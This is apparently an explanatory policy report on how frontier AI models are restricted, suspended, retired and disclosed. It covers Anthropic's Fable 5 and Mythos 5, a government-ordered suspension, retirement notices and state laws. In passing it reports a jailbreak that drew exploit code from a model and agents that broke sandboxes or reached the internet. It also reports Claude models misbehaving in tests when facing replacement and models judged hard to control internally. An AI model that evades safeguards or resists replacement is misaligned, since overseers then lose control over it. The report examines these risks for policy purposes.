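Evaluators often need model versions that ordinary customers never see. For Mythos 5, the June successor to Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave outside testers versions with harmlessness training, which teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests, versions without it, or both. In the August post, Anthropic said that some early-access partners, as well as cyber evaluators, also work with reduced safeguards. The security incidents that prompted the post happened on outside organisations' systems, so Anthropic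 asked everyone testing unreleased models in this way to commit to best practices.

A disclosure that mentions "government access" should say whether the government is testing the model, using it or deciding who else may have it. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5 before its release. The US government's role is less clear. Anthropic discussed Mythos Preview's capabilities with US officials, and Verdict's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 with new safeguards and API access* describes the first release of Mythos 5 as a partnership with the US government. The government later ordered the suspension of Mythos 5, and Anthropic then restored access for a set of US organisations with the government's approval. None of this establishes whether US agencies use the model themselves.

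The newest tier, for vetted customers, replaced much of the original partner programme. On 6 October Anthropic launched an expanded Cyber Verification Program with three levels of access that security teams can apply for. It moved the Glasswing members into one of these, Specialized Access. Life scientists have a parallel programme. Applications are an improvement on invitations because an organisation can at least find out that a tier exists and ask to join it.

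How long Anthropic keeps vetted customers' data can also affect how well it detects misuse. According to the current model's product page, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic keeps customers' data for 30 days by default to monitor safety. Some customers in the cyber programme who already had agreements that Anthropic would store none of their data can keep those agreements until a system for monitoring data on customers' own computers is ready. Anthropic may therefore monitor some organisations in the programme more closely than others.

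None of these tiers includes the largest known group of people who used Anthropic's models with reduced safeguards. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports, from Anthropic's published figures, that roughly 50,000 contractors used models without the filters meant to stop help with biological weapons. The contractors were conversing with the models and rating them to provide training feedback, and the gap lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. Outside vendors had vetted them, and many of those vendors could not have screened out even relatively unskilled attackers. A setting intended only for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing this. But if asked in 2025 who could use its models without these filters, the company would probably have named employees and evaluators, because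 the contractors had this access by mistake and would not have been on an access list.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5: one model under two names

On 9 June Anthropic released one set of weights under two names, Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for vetted partners. The two differ in their classifiers, which are separate programs that check a conversation and intervene when they detect a dangerous subject. Fable 5 has extra classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model by training on its answers, and work on building competing frontier models.

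Suppose a customer asks Fable 5 to write an exploit. In Anthropic's apps, a classifier detects the request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the app tells the customer about the switch. Through the API, the request fails by default and the customer's software receives a reason, though a programmer can choose to have another model answer. A partner who sends the same request to Mythos 5 gets an answer from that model. According to Anthropic, the classifiers intervene in less than 5% of Fable 5 sessions.

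On cybersecurity tests, Mythos 5 scored far higher than Opus 4.8, while Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 because Opus 4.8 was producing the answers. In June, the statement "the model is publicly available" was therefore true of the weights but misleading about their most dangerous abilities. Calling the model "restricted" would also have been wrong, because the weights were in public use.

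Existing definitions don't settle which models count as restricted. Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023) defines restricting a model as limiting it to a smaller set of uses. By that definition, Fable 5, the version on general sale, is restricted. In ordinary speech, however, the restricted model is Mythos 5, because few people have access to it.

The safeguards can also change while the name and weights stay the same. Two days after the launch, Anthropic revised the system card because it had changed how Fable 5 handled requests about building frontier models. After the change, an Opus model took over such requests. Someone who tested Fable 5 on 10 June and published the results a week later would have described safeguards that had since changed. A status disclosure therefore needs to date the safeguard configuration as well as any pause.

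"Without safeguards" could describe a model that lacks only some classifiers or one that also lacks trained refusals. Mythos 5 lacks some of Fable 5's classifiers but still has whatever refusals its training gave it. A helpful-only version, which is considerably more dangerous, lacks those refusals too, so its weights are different.

Anthropic kept the two names for later versions. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing. Anthropic considers the new safeguards equally robust. That may well be true if the earlier classifiers often blocked harmless requests, as the company expected when it rushed to launch Fable 5. But customers could not tell from the names alone that the boundary between Fable and Mythos had moved.

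Anthropic describes Mythos 5.2 as available to vetted organisations through its verification programmes. But business customers on the Claude Enterprise plan can also use it through Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws, without joining the cyber programme. They get a narrower tool, which probably carries less risk than direct access to the model, but they are still users of Mythos 5.2, and a list of verified organisations would leave them out.

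In its published test results, Anthropic marks which scores belong to Fable 5.2 and which to Mythos 5.2, and notes where it tested Claude Opus 5.5 "without safeguards". Status announcements could make the same distinctions with almost no extra effort.

### GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages after the August pause in its development. According to the company's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), the rollout began on 3 September with a limited set of organisations. Paying ChatGPT users, programmers using the API, and customers of Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud platforms were to follow "over the coming days". The public version refuses advanced cybersecurity requests. OpenAI planned to offer looser cyber safeguards, and access for more users, through a programme called Daybreak.

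So Astra had two release schedules, one for the model and a slower one for its cyber capabilities. The first moved quickly, and by 17 November OpenAI had already presented GPT-6.2 Astra as its new frontier model. The second is harder to follow. Anthropic's comparison of Mythos 5.2 with its competitors lists a cybersecurity score for "GPT-6 Cyber" in the GPT-6 Astra column. This suggests that OpenAI, too, has a separately named version for security work, as it did with GPT-5.6 Cyber. A competitor's table isn't enough to establish whether the two share weights or who can use the cyber version.

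Access to Google's Gemini 4 Argon was also limited at first, Business Today reported in October. Google had announced it as its new frontier model on 30 September, according to 9to5Google's *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model* (September 2026). Argon's status in late November is uncertain. Anthropic used a different Google model, Gemini 4 Carbon, in its November comparison, perhaps because Argon was still hard to obtain or because Anthropic thought Carbon was the better match.

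### Models known mainly by their results

People outside a company sometimes learn about an unreleased model because it has produced something remarkable. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article of 24 November, reports that a mathematician at Anthropic relied on a "research" version of Claude, which the company has not released, for a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis. This conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers had been open for more than 150 years. Whether the proof is correct has no bearing on the model's status or on who else could use it. The article identifies only the mathematician as a user. "Research version" could mean a general model that Anthropic had not finished, a variant trained for mathematics, or an ordinary internal model with more computing time.

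OpenAI published far more of its model's work. On 6 October, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, it released 722 manuscripts produced by an unreleased model, many with proofs in a form that a computer can check. Mathematicians can examine the results in detail without access to the model. The manuscripts show that the model ran, presumably a great deal, before that date, but not whether it was still running on the day of publication. OpenAI had resumed internal use of its most capable models only five days earlier, after the September pause, and it may have produced the manuscripts before the pause, after it, or both.

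Outsiders may wrongly assume that a model known for an impressive result is in regular use. OpenAI's long-horizon model, for example, was known for its geometry result while staff access to it was paused and restored out of public view.

Anthropic's August risk report discloses the status of models that readers cannot identify. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported on 14 August that the company had revealed a model more capable than Mythos 5. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic described two internal models. Model 1 is broadly similar to Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, and the company did not expect to deploy it widely, even among staff. Model 2 is "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5" and for internal use only.

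Those few facts are more useful for judging risk than the proof of a famous theorem, because they indicate roughly how capable the models are and which tiers will get them. But the labels are not stable identifiers, so nobody outside Anthropic can connect the two disclosures. The Claude behind the Riemann proof could be Model 2, a descendant of it or something unrelated.

### Should the strongest models stay inside?

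In late November the question was whether companies should keep future frontier models internal permanently. Mills based her account on more than two dozen unnamed sources familiar with the debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. They told her that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, that these models were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. Some people inside and outside the companies wanted to reserve new models for internal use, while others wanted to stop training new ones altogether.

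Two dozen sources are a lot for such a story, so the debate is very likely real. They are weaker evidence of how many employees hold these views, since worried people have more reason to talk to a journalist. The claim that internal models are "far" more powerful is hard to check. In August, Anthropic described Model 2 as only somewhat better than Mythos 5. The gap may have grown in three months, or the sources may have had other models in mind.

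Public evidence supports part of what they said. Unreleased models took part in the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic documented Mythos Preview's reckless behaviour inside the company. But both cases are also evidence against treating internal use as the safe alternative. An Anthropic spokesperson made this argument on the record, telling Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility starts in training and includes its own use of models.

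The sensible policy depends on the danger. If the main worry is misuse by criminals or hostile governments, limiting a model to staff removes most potential misusers, though theft and disloyal employees remain risks. But one researcher quoted by Mills feared that models smarter than people would trick them. That fear is an argument for stopping training or internal use. Keeping the model from customers would do little to address it, since the model would still be in use on its developer's own systems.

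Some who favour keeping models internal imagine that companies would still sell products for business, science or mathematics that draw on the strongest models. Claude Security already works somewhat like this for customers outside the verification programme. A company could then call a model "internal" while thousands of businesses depended on its output.

OpenAI's spokesperson told Mills that new safety requirements could slow its releases, but that statement doesn't cover internal use. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company had delayed pretraining of a recent model to allow for more security. This is the kind of pause OpenAI announced in its posts, but the Axios article gives neither the date nor the model's name.

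## Suspending and retiring models already on the market

Withdrawing a released model is harder to hide than halting a training run, because customers notice at once when their requests fail. A developer may suspend access in an emergency or retire the model on a date it announced beforehand. If the weights are public, the developer may also stop hosting the model while other people keep running their copies. Customers can't tell from a failed request alone who decided to withdraw the model, whether staff still use it, or whether it is coming back.

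### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026 and switched both off that Friday evening. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, the company had received an export control directive at 5:21 pm Eastern time. The directive barred foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from accessing either model. The company's other models stayed available.

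The government restricted foreign access to the models, and Anthropic, with few alternatives, took them offline for everyone. In a letter quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company to obtain a licence before transferring them "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". US citizens and lawful residents could have kept using Fable 5, but the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

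Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a "jailbreak", a prompting method that got around Fable 5's safeguards, and reported it to Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on 11 June during a White House call about something else, and that officials then sent him to the treasury secretary. At least five other companies also called the administration, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model before they ordered it to. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government then called at 1 pm and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down.

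Anthropic's statement that evening mentioned neither the request nor the deadline. Someone who read only the statement would have thought the letter was the government's first action. A source familiar with the government's thinking blamed Anthropic for not fixing the flaw or pausing access itself. A source close to the company countered that Anthropic had told officials about the launch several times and that they hadn't objected. Both sources were anonymous and had a side to defend, but by both accounts, Anthropic had a chance to suspend the model voluntarily and declined.

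The reasons are harder to establish than the order of events. Anthropic wrote that the letter gave no specifics about the danger. The company understood the problem to be the jailbreak, which got Fable 5 to find software flaws and, in one case, write code to exploit one. Anthropic later tested other models, and all of them could reproduce that exploit, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5. Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic had shown Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the findings. This is fairly good evidence that the jailbreak itself added little danger.

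The government may have had other reasons for the order. Herrera and Nolan cite reporting by The Washington Post that the National Security Agency had wanted emergency controls before Fable 5 was released. Officials had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and Anthropic later told them it had added about 50 more. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told Congress in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). Asked whether his bureau had done that evaluation, he pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Yet according to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers had tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the company improved them and considered them "extraordinarily strong". Kessler's testimony doesn't explain how this reported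 view fits with the order.

The order was a confidential "is informed" letter, which the department can use to tell a single company that it now needs an export licence. The public learned of the letter from Axios, which reported it first, and from Anthropic's statement that evening. Bloomberg published the text four days later. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that the rules cover this case, because someone who sends a prompt never receives the model's weights or code.

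No customer kept access to either model. Anthropic also barred its foreign staff, but didn't say whether its American staff continued using them. The model almost certainly kept running somewhere, since Anthropic trained a new classifier to protect it and government researchers tested the result. "Suspended" accurately described customers' access but left the model's status inside the company unclear.

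### How Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came back

Mythos 5 returned first, on 26 June, but only for some users. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for organisations listed in an annex to a second letter, for their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign staff. He kept the right to change the list "at any time". A source told Reuters that the list held more than 100 companies and institutions. A lawyer at a free speech organisation complained in Reuters' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026) that "no one knows how these companies are picked". On the same day, OpenAI said it was delaying the full public launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, which also restricted access but did not take away a model that customers had already built on.

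Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June. According to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, Reuters reported the news first, citing an unnamed source, and Anthropic confirmed it within hours. Anthropic's announcement was better than most restart notices of 2026 because it came out a day before access resumed, listed the products where Fable 5 would reappear, and explained what had changed.

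| Change of status | When it happened | When it became public |
|---|---|---|
| Officials ask Anthropic to withdraw the models | 11–12 June | By 13 June, through news reports |
| Government restricts foreign nationals' access | 12 June, 5:21 pm | 12 June; full text 16 June |
| Anthropic disables both models for all customers | 12 June, by about 10 pm | 12 June |
| Government allows Mythos 5 for listed US organisations | 26 June | 26 June |
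| Government withdraws the controls | 30 June | 30 June |
| Fable 5 returns to Anthropic's own products | 1 July | Announced 30 June |
| Fable 5 returns to Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's platforms | "As quickly as possible" after 30 June | No date in the announcement |

The controls lasted 18 days, and users of Anthropic's own products were without Fable 5 for slightly longer. It is less clear when access to Mythos 5 fully resumed. By 30 June nobody needed a licence for it, but Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over access for its wider group of partners. The next day, the company said in a one-line update that access to both models had been "restored", but it didn't specify which partners it meant, so some organisations may still have been waiting after the legal restriction ended.

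Fable 5 also came back with different safeguards. The new classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during coding and debugging. So when a programmer resumed an interrupted project on 1 July, the older Claude Opus 4.8 might have answered some requests that Fable 5 would have answered in June.

Some customers had paid specifically to use the model. VTC News' *Người dùng Claude Fable 5 chật vật đòi tiền từ Anthropic* reports that Anthropic offered partial refunds only to people who had bought or upgraded a plan between 9 and 14 June. Customers in the European Union had more success getting refunds, because EU law lets them cancel a digital service within 14 days without giving a reason. After the model returned, subscribers could spend up to half their weekly allowance on Fable 5 until 7 July, a deadline that Anthropic later extended to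 12 July, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

The dispute lasted as long as it did partly because nobody had agreed how serious a jailbreak must be to justify withdrawing a model. Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks on how much capability they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they work for, how much effort an attacker needs, and how easily others could find them. The company promises to start "preliminary mitigations" immediately for the worst cases. It doesn't state a score at which it would suspend a model, so customers still can't predict the next suspension.

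### How a retirement notice works

A planned retirement gives customers time to switch models. On 2 June 2026, for example, OpenAI notified developers that it would remove the image model gpt-image-1-mini from its API on 1 December and recommended gpt-image-2 as a replacement, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*. Customers had 182 days to test the replacement, adjust their prompts and change the model name in their software. After the shutdown date, requests that use the old name fail.

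The recommended replacement can go out of date during the notice period. OpenAI now recommends two newer image models in place of gpt-image-1-mini, both released on 4 November. Customers who moved promptly in June tested a model that is no longer recommended, while those who waited for the newer ones had 27 days. This will probably happen often, since *OpenAI API models*, a list on endoflife.date, a site that tracks when software loses support, shows seven new models between 26 October and 19 November.

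A successor's price also matters, because a notice can name a technically suitable model that a small business may not be able to afford. In *Clarification needed*, the customer losing gpt-5-mini asked whether there would be another replacement in the same price range besides gpt-5.4-mini.

Many of the people affected never receive the developer's notice because they use the model through another company's product. In *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026*, Make warned users of its automation software that workflows built on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 would fail after that date. Make said Anthropic was "deprecating" the models on 15 June, but in Anthropic's terminology a deprecated model still works until it is retired. A reader who knew Anthropic's definition could have assumed from Make's headline that the models would keep working after 15 June.

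Retirement notices can also contain mistakes. A forum post, *Deprecation notice*, reproduces an OpenAI email listing models due to shut down during 2026, and includes a correction that one of them, text-embedding-3-small, would remain available. That model turns text into lists of numbers for searching. Replacing it usually means reprocessing every stored document, so the mistake could have caused a customer a lot of unnecessary work.

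### How much notice the companies promise

Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. Under an earlier version of the policy, it promised at least six months, with a footnoted qualification, and guaranteed at launch that each model would stay available until a set date at least a year away. The shorter period suits a company that replaces its models every few months and needs the hardware, but it is tight for a hospital or bank that must validate each software change.

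The promise may not cover restricted models. According to endoflife.date, Mythos 5 has no published retirement date because only approved customers can use it. Those customers include organisations that defend critical infrastructure, which need a firm date at least as much as ordinary subscribers do.

OpenAI's minimum notice period depends on the type of model. Geeks' *OpenAI API Shutdown Dates 2026* gives at least three months for specialised versions, such as those tuned for chat or coding, and as little as two weeks for previews. OpenAI can also shorten these periods for safety or legal reasons. In October 2026, it gave three months' notice that it would shut down dated versions of GPT-4o, and one customer objected publicly that this was less than the required notice. Whether the customer was right depends on which category those versions belong to, which isn't obvious from their names.

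In late 2025, Google's Gemini API documentation listed the earliest date on which each stable model might shut down, with the exact date to follow later. Preview models got at least two weeks' notice. A cautious customer has to treat the earliest date as the shutdown date, even though the model may run for months longer. Anthropic's old guarantee was more useful for planning because it gave a date before which nothing would change.

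### Retired from one product, recommended in another

OpenAI planned to remove GPT-5.5 from ChatGPT and from Codex, its coding product, on 14 October 2026, but to keep it in the API. GPT-5.5 is the recommended replacement for API users of the original GPT-5, which shuts down there on 11 December.

It is not improper to remove a model from ChatGPT before the API, since a chat product with fewer choices is simpler to use and support, and programmers need longer to switch. But OpenAI's list for programmers covers only the API, so it doesn't show whether GPT-5.5 was removed from ChatGPT on schedule. A statement that GPT-5.5 "was retired" needs to specify which product it was retired from.

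The removal of GPT-4o is the clearest example of the problems short notice causes. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, the day it launched GPT-5, without warning users. Many were upset, some because they had built working habits around the model and others because they valued its warmth in conversation. Within about a day, Sam Altman said that paying subscribers would get it back, and he later promised plenty of notice before any future removal.

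OpenAI gave ChatGPT users, the people most likely to be personally attached to the model, 15 days' notice before retiring it from ChatGPT for good in February 2026. It had given programmers using the chatgpt-4o-latest version in the API about three months, VentureBeat reported.

OpenAI had a reasonable case for retiring GPT-4o. Only 0.1% of daily users still chose it by then, according to Artificial Intelligence Pulse's *OpenAI Retiring GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on February 13* (2026), and keeping an old model running takes hardware that could serve everyone else. But ChatGPT has so many users that 0.1% was probably hundreds of thousands of people. More notice would have let them save their work and try alternatives, though it would not have given them a replacement with the same conversational style.

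### What Anthropic's preservation pledge covers

On 4 November 2025, Anthropic pledged to keep model weights and gave several reasons. In tests with invented scenarios, some Claude models had behaved badly when they faced replacement, so making retirement less final might make models safer. When a model is retired, users who value it lose access and researchers lose the chance to study it. The company also thought it possible, though very uncertain, that models have interests that retirement could harm.

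Anthropic also promised to interview each model about its development and use before retiring it, record any preferences it states about future models, and store the record with the weights. The company did not promise to act on those preferences. In a trial, Claude Sonnet 3.6 gave mostly neutral answers about retirement and requested a standard procedure and more help for users. Anthropic adopted versions of both.

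Anthropic has since described an exception to the pledge for extreme cases, such as a legal requirement to delete a model. The pledge also excludes models that staff used only a little and internal models from before November 2025. It lasts for at least the life of the company, so it is unclear what it would require of a buyer or a bankruptcy court.

Anthropic has done more for Claude Opus 3 than it promised by keeping the model available to paying subscribers after its formal retirement, but it hasn't made this a rule. For Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Make's notice gave customers only the names of replacement models.

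A "preserved" model may be unused in storage or in daily use. Anthropic could run it to compare it with a successor, produce training data, or power an internal tool without breaking its pledge. The pledge gives nobody outside the company a right to use the model or to be told who is using it. This hardly matters for a model retired because it was outdated, but it would matter a great deal for one withdrawn because it was dangerous.

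Preserving the weights also doesn't preserve the whole product. To recreate Fable 5 as customers used it on 10 June 2026, Anthropic would need the classifiers in force that day and a working copy of Opus 4.8 to answer the blocked requests. The company has not publicly promised to keep complete configurations like this.

### Repeating a study after the model has gone

Researchers need to run the same model again to check a published result. If one team reports that a model gives worse medical advice to people who write in dialect, another team has to run the same questions through the same weights with the same settings. Testing a successor can't settle whether the original finding was right, because a different result could come from an error in the study or from the change of model.

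Dated version names help researchers repeat a study only while those versions remain available. A study that used gpt-5-2025-08-07 is repeatable until 11 December 2026, about 16 months after the model's release. Academic publishing is slow, so a paper may come out when little of that time remains. A study that used a general name, such as chat-latest, may become unrepeatable much sooner, unless someone can test which model the interface was serving.

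In March 2023 OpenAI gave three days' notice that it would end access to code-davinci-002, a coding model that researchers had used in roughly a hundred papers. After researchers objected, OpenAI kept the model available to them. Serving researchers costs a developer far less than serving the public, since a replication may need only a few thousand requests. Anthropic has decided to offer Opus 3 through the API by request, which could also give researchers the access they need. Access by request would be a sensible default for retired models that pose no special danger.

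### Public weights can't be recalled

A developer that has published a model's weights can stop hosting the model, but downloaded copies keep working because running one requires no contact with the developer. People can also pass copies on or share fine-tuned versions under new names.

Google's removal of Gemma from AI Studio, its website for trying out models, shows how little such a withdrawal limits access. At the end of October 2025, Senator Marsha Blackburn complained to Google that Gemma, a family of models with public weights, had invented a sexual assault allegation against her and supplied links that didn't support it. Within days, Google took Gemma off AI Studio but left it available to developers through the API. Google said that people who weren't developers had been asking Gemma factual questions on the site, a use it had never intended.

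The removal was a reasonable response to the problem Google described, since someone who types a question into a website is more likely to mistake the reply for fact than a programmer who has installed the model. But the weights were still available for download, and existing copies could produce the same false allegation. Google's licence at the time required users to delete their copies if Google terminated their rights for a breach. To enforce this, Google would have had to find out who held the copies.

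A statement that a model with public weights was "removed" needs to specify what the developer removed: a web page, an API, the official download or the licence to use the model. None of these removals ends the model's use. In the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic found that Kimi K2.7 was one of the models that could reproduce the disputed exploit. Its developer, the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has published the weights of its Kimi models. The US government could force Fable 5 offline in an evening, but a letter to Moonshot could not have withdrawn weights that people had already downloaded.

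## What the law requires developers to report

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that require developers of the most powerful AI models to report on them. None of these laws requires a developer to tell the public that it has paused, shelved or retired a model. Most of the public reports are required only when a model is released, so a model that only the developer's staff use appears mainly in confidential summaries for a government agency.

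California's law took effect on 1 January 2026. The New York and Illinois laws start a year later, too late to cover any of the pauses described above. The White House accord that six technology companies signed in September 2026 is voluntary.

### Whom California's law covers

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law on 29 September 2025. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a more ambitious earlier bill, and a California State Assembly analysis called SB 53's approach "very light-touch".

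*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in the AGORA archive of AI laws, reproduces the law's text. The law defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained or started to train such a model. A "large frontier developer" also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting its affiliates. Only large frontier developers must publish a safety framework or report on internal use, and the fines apply only to them.

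A company that plans a training run of 3 × 10²⁶ operations becomes a frontier developer when the run starts, because the law counts the computing power it intends to use. The model itself becomes a frontier model only when training passes 10²⁶ operations. If the company pauses training at 8 × 10²⁵, it could argue that the partly trained model isn't yet a frontier model, even if staff are already using it.

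Under SB 53, a developer "deploys" a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, unless it does so primarily to develop or evaluate the model. Internal use is therefore not deployment, no matter how many employees use the model.

A restricted release usually counts as deployment under California's law. Anthropic's Glasswing partners used Mythos Preview to find flaws in their own software, so on a plain reading the company deployed the model, even though the public never got access to it. Giving a model to an outside laboratory only for testing does not count as deployment. Early access for selected customers is harder to classify, because a customer may test a model and rely on it in the same week.

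### What the public gets to see

SB 53 requires two public documents. The first is a safety framework, which a large developer must publish and follow. It describes how the company manages "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

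The framework must cover ten topics, several of which apply to models that are never released. The developer must explain how it reviews its risk assessments when deciding to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". It must also explain how it secures unreleased weights and how it handles the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of the change. A company that says it is rewriting its safety policy, as OpenAI did in August 2026, can therefore leave the old version online until the new one is ready, but it must follow the old version until then.

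The second document is a transparency report, due by the time a company deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. It gives the release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses and general restrictions on use. Large developers add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the role of outside evaluators, and other steps they took under the framework. A system card that contains all this meets the requirement.

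The report must give the model's release date, but not the date of any later change in status. SB 53 doesn't require a new report when the developer suspends or retires the model. Anthropic could therefore have met this duty for Fable 5 in June 2026 without changing its report during the 18 days when the government's controls kept the model from customers. It is less clear when a change to safeguards requires a new report, because each company explains in its own framework how it decides that a modification is substantial enough to need one.

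Companies may redact either document to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years.

### Confidential summaries of internal use

Section 22757.12(d) of SB 53 contains the main duty to report on internal models. A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. It must do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses and communicates in writing.

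Each part of this duty is narrow. The agency gets a summary, and SB 53 gives it no express power to demand the full assessment. The summary concerns risk, so the statute doesn't require a company to list its internal models, how many staff use them or when their status changed. A company could write one summary for all its models. It could also choose a six-month schedule and argue that this was reasonable.

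A pause can begin and end between two summaries. OpenAI's broad pause of September 2026 lasted 11 days at most. Even if the company reported every three months, California might have learned of the pause only after work had resumed, or not at all if the summary covered only the risks that remained.

The summaries are exempt from California's public records law. An earlier version of the bill would have required developers to disclose risk assessments of internal models publicly, but amendments replaced this with confidential summaries for the agency, according to a California Legislature analysis. The same amendments cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections.

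Some secrecy is defensible, because a full assessment of a model that can break into well-defended systems might help an attacker or a competitor. But the legislature could have kept the assessments confidential and still required developers to state publicly, in one line, that a model was in internal use.

### Incidents, false statements and whistleblowers

A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The agency's reporting form asks whether the incident involved internal use.

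Most serious failures inside a company will not meet the definition of a critical safety incident. Three of the four kinds require actual harm: death or injury caused by theft of or tampering with model weights, death or injury caused by loss of control of a model, or harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. In the fourth kind, a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

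OpenAI's incidents of 2026 show how high the reporting threshold is. Public accounts of the July attack on Hugging Face don't suggest that anyone was hurt or that the damage approached $1 billion, so only the deception category could apply. OpenAI had meant the test behind the attack to measure hacking, so the exception for tests might not apply, but it is uncertain whether the models deceived OpenAI itself. The case of the agent that reached the internet on 20 September is closer to the statutory wording, although getting past a technical barrier isn't necessarily deception. A cautious lawyer might have filed a report in both cases. The public can't find out whether OpenAI did, because incident reports are also exempt from the public records law. From January 2027 the agency will publish an annual report of anonymised, aggregated information on incidents.

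SB 53 also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers must not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. Good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances are exempt.

This ban could apply to a status announcement. If a company said it had shut down a dangerous model while 400 engineers were still using it, the statement would probably be misleading about how the company managed the risk. The ban is much weaker against a statement that was true when the company made it but later went out of date. SB 53 does not expressly require a company to correct such a statement. OpenAI's September pause announcement, for example, was out of date for 22 days.

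The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and only California's attorney general can sue for it. A single fine is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that could face one. The damage a lawsuit would do to a company's reputation is probably a bigger deterrent.

Employees could alert the authorities to violations or dangers that a company's reports leave out. SB 53 protects "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a specific and substantial catastrophic danger, or a violation of the law, to the attorney general, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports and send monthly updates to the person who made the report.

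An engineer who only uses a shelved model probably isn't a covered employee under SB 53, though California's general whistleblower law still applies to an engineer who reports a violation. Keeping a shelved model in use is not in itself a violation, and SB 53 does not protect someone who only wants to tell a journalist that the model is still running.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025 and an amendment to it on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's alert. The amended text, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaces the first version with provisions that closely follow SB 53 and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

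New York's act has nearly the same thresholds, definition of "deploy", framework and transparency report requirements, and ban on false statements as California's. It covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. Reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe that it did. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Kwon and Casper point out that the act has no whistleblower provisions equivalent to California's.

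New York's rules on internal-use summaries are somewhat stricter than California's. A developer needs the office's agreement to depart from the three-month schedule, whereas in California it can set another reasonable schedule itself. New York's office may also share the summaries with other government bodies. California's SB 53 expressly allows this for incident and whistleblower reports but has no such provision for the summaries.

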